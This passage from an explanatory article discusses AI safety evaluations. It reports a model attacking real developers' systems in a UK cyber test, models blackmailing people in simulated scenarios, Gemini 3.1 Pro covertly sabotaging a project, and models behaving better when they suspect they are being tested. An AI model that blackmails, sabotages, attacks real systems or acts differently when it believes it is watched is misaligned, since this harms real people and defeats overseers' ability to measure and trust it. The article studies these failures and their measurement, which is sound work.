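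The model was trying to solve the challenge it had been given, and nothing suggests that it wanted to hurt anyone. Anthropic investigated separate incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during tests, and described biased reasoning and recklessness. Claude Mythos 5 did worse than Anthropic's other models on tests of these traits. The company couldn't find a single root cause, but said that biased reasoning had become less common in its released models over time. Poor reasoning contributed to these incidents, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. A perfectly logical machine would not have made that error, but it might still have attacked if it cared only about the challenge.

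iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* adds AISI's warning that the test conditions don't reflect how customers use the model. That limits what the incident says about everyday risk. The people on the receiving end were real, though, whatever the model believed about them.

### Fictional victims and suspicious models

Kyle, the founder and the overruled project leader are all fictional, and a model may detect this. If it does, it might behave well because it infers that someone is watching, or badly because nobody can get hurt, much as a person will shoot opponents in a video game.

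The evidence mostly suggests that models do less harm when they suspect they are being tested. Salib reports that when Anthropic's researchers asked the models in the 2025 experiments to consider whether they were in a test, those that suspected one did less harm. Lynch and colleagues mention a later experiment in which researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of suspecting a test, and its rate of blackmail rose from zero to about 7 percent.

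A measurement can be badly distorted if the model suspects it is being tested. Suppose a model blackmails people in 10 percent of the runs in which it believes the story and in none of the runs in which it suspects a test. If it is suspicious in 90 percent of runs, researchers will measure a blackmail rate of 0.1 × 10 = 1 percent. In a real office, where it had no reason to be suspicious, the rate would be 10 percent.

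The evidence from Gemini 3.1 Pro is less clear. In 12 of its 20 runs of the sabotage scenario, it wrote that it might be in a test, more often than any other model. It covertly sabotaged the project in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to support a conclusion. A model can also suspect a test without writing it down, so Gemini may have suspected one in more than 12 runs.

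The way researchers find these scenarios also distorts the results. Lynch and colleagues searched for failures by adjusting a scenario's details until some model misbehaved, then ran the same scenario on the other models. They developed the sabotage scenario mainly by testing Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model that scores zero may be safer, or it may misbehave in a different scenario. Twenty runs are also too few to rank models with similar scores.
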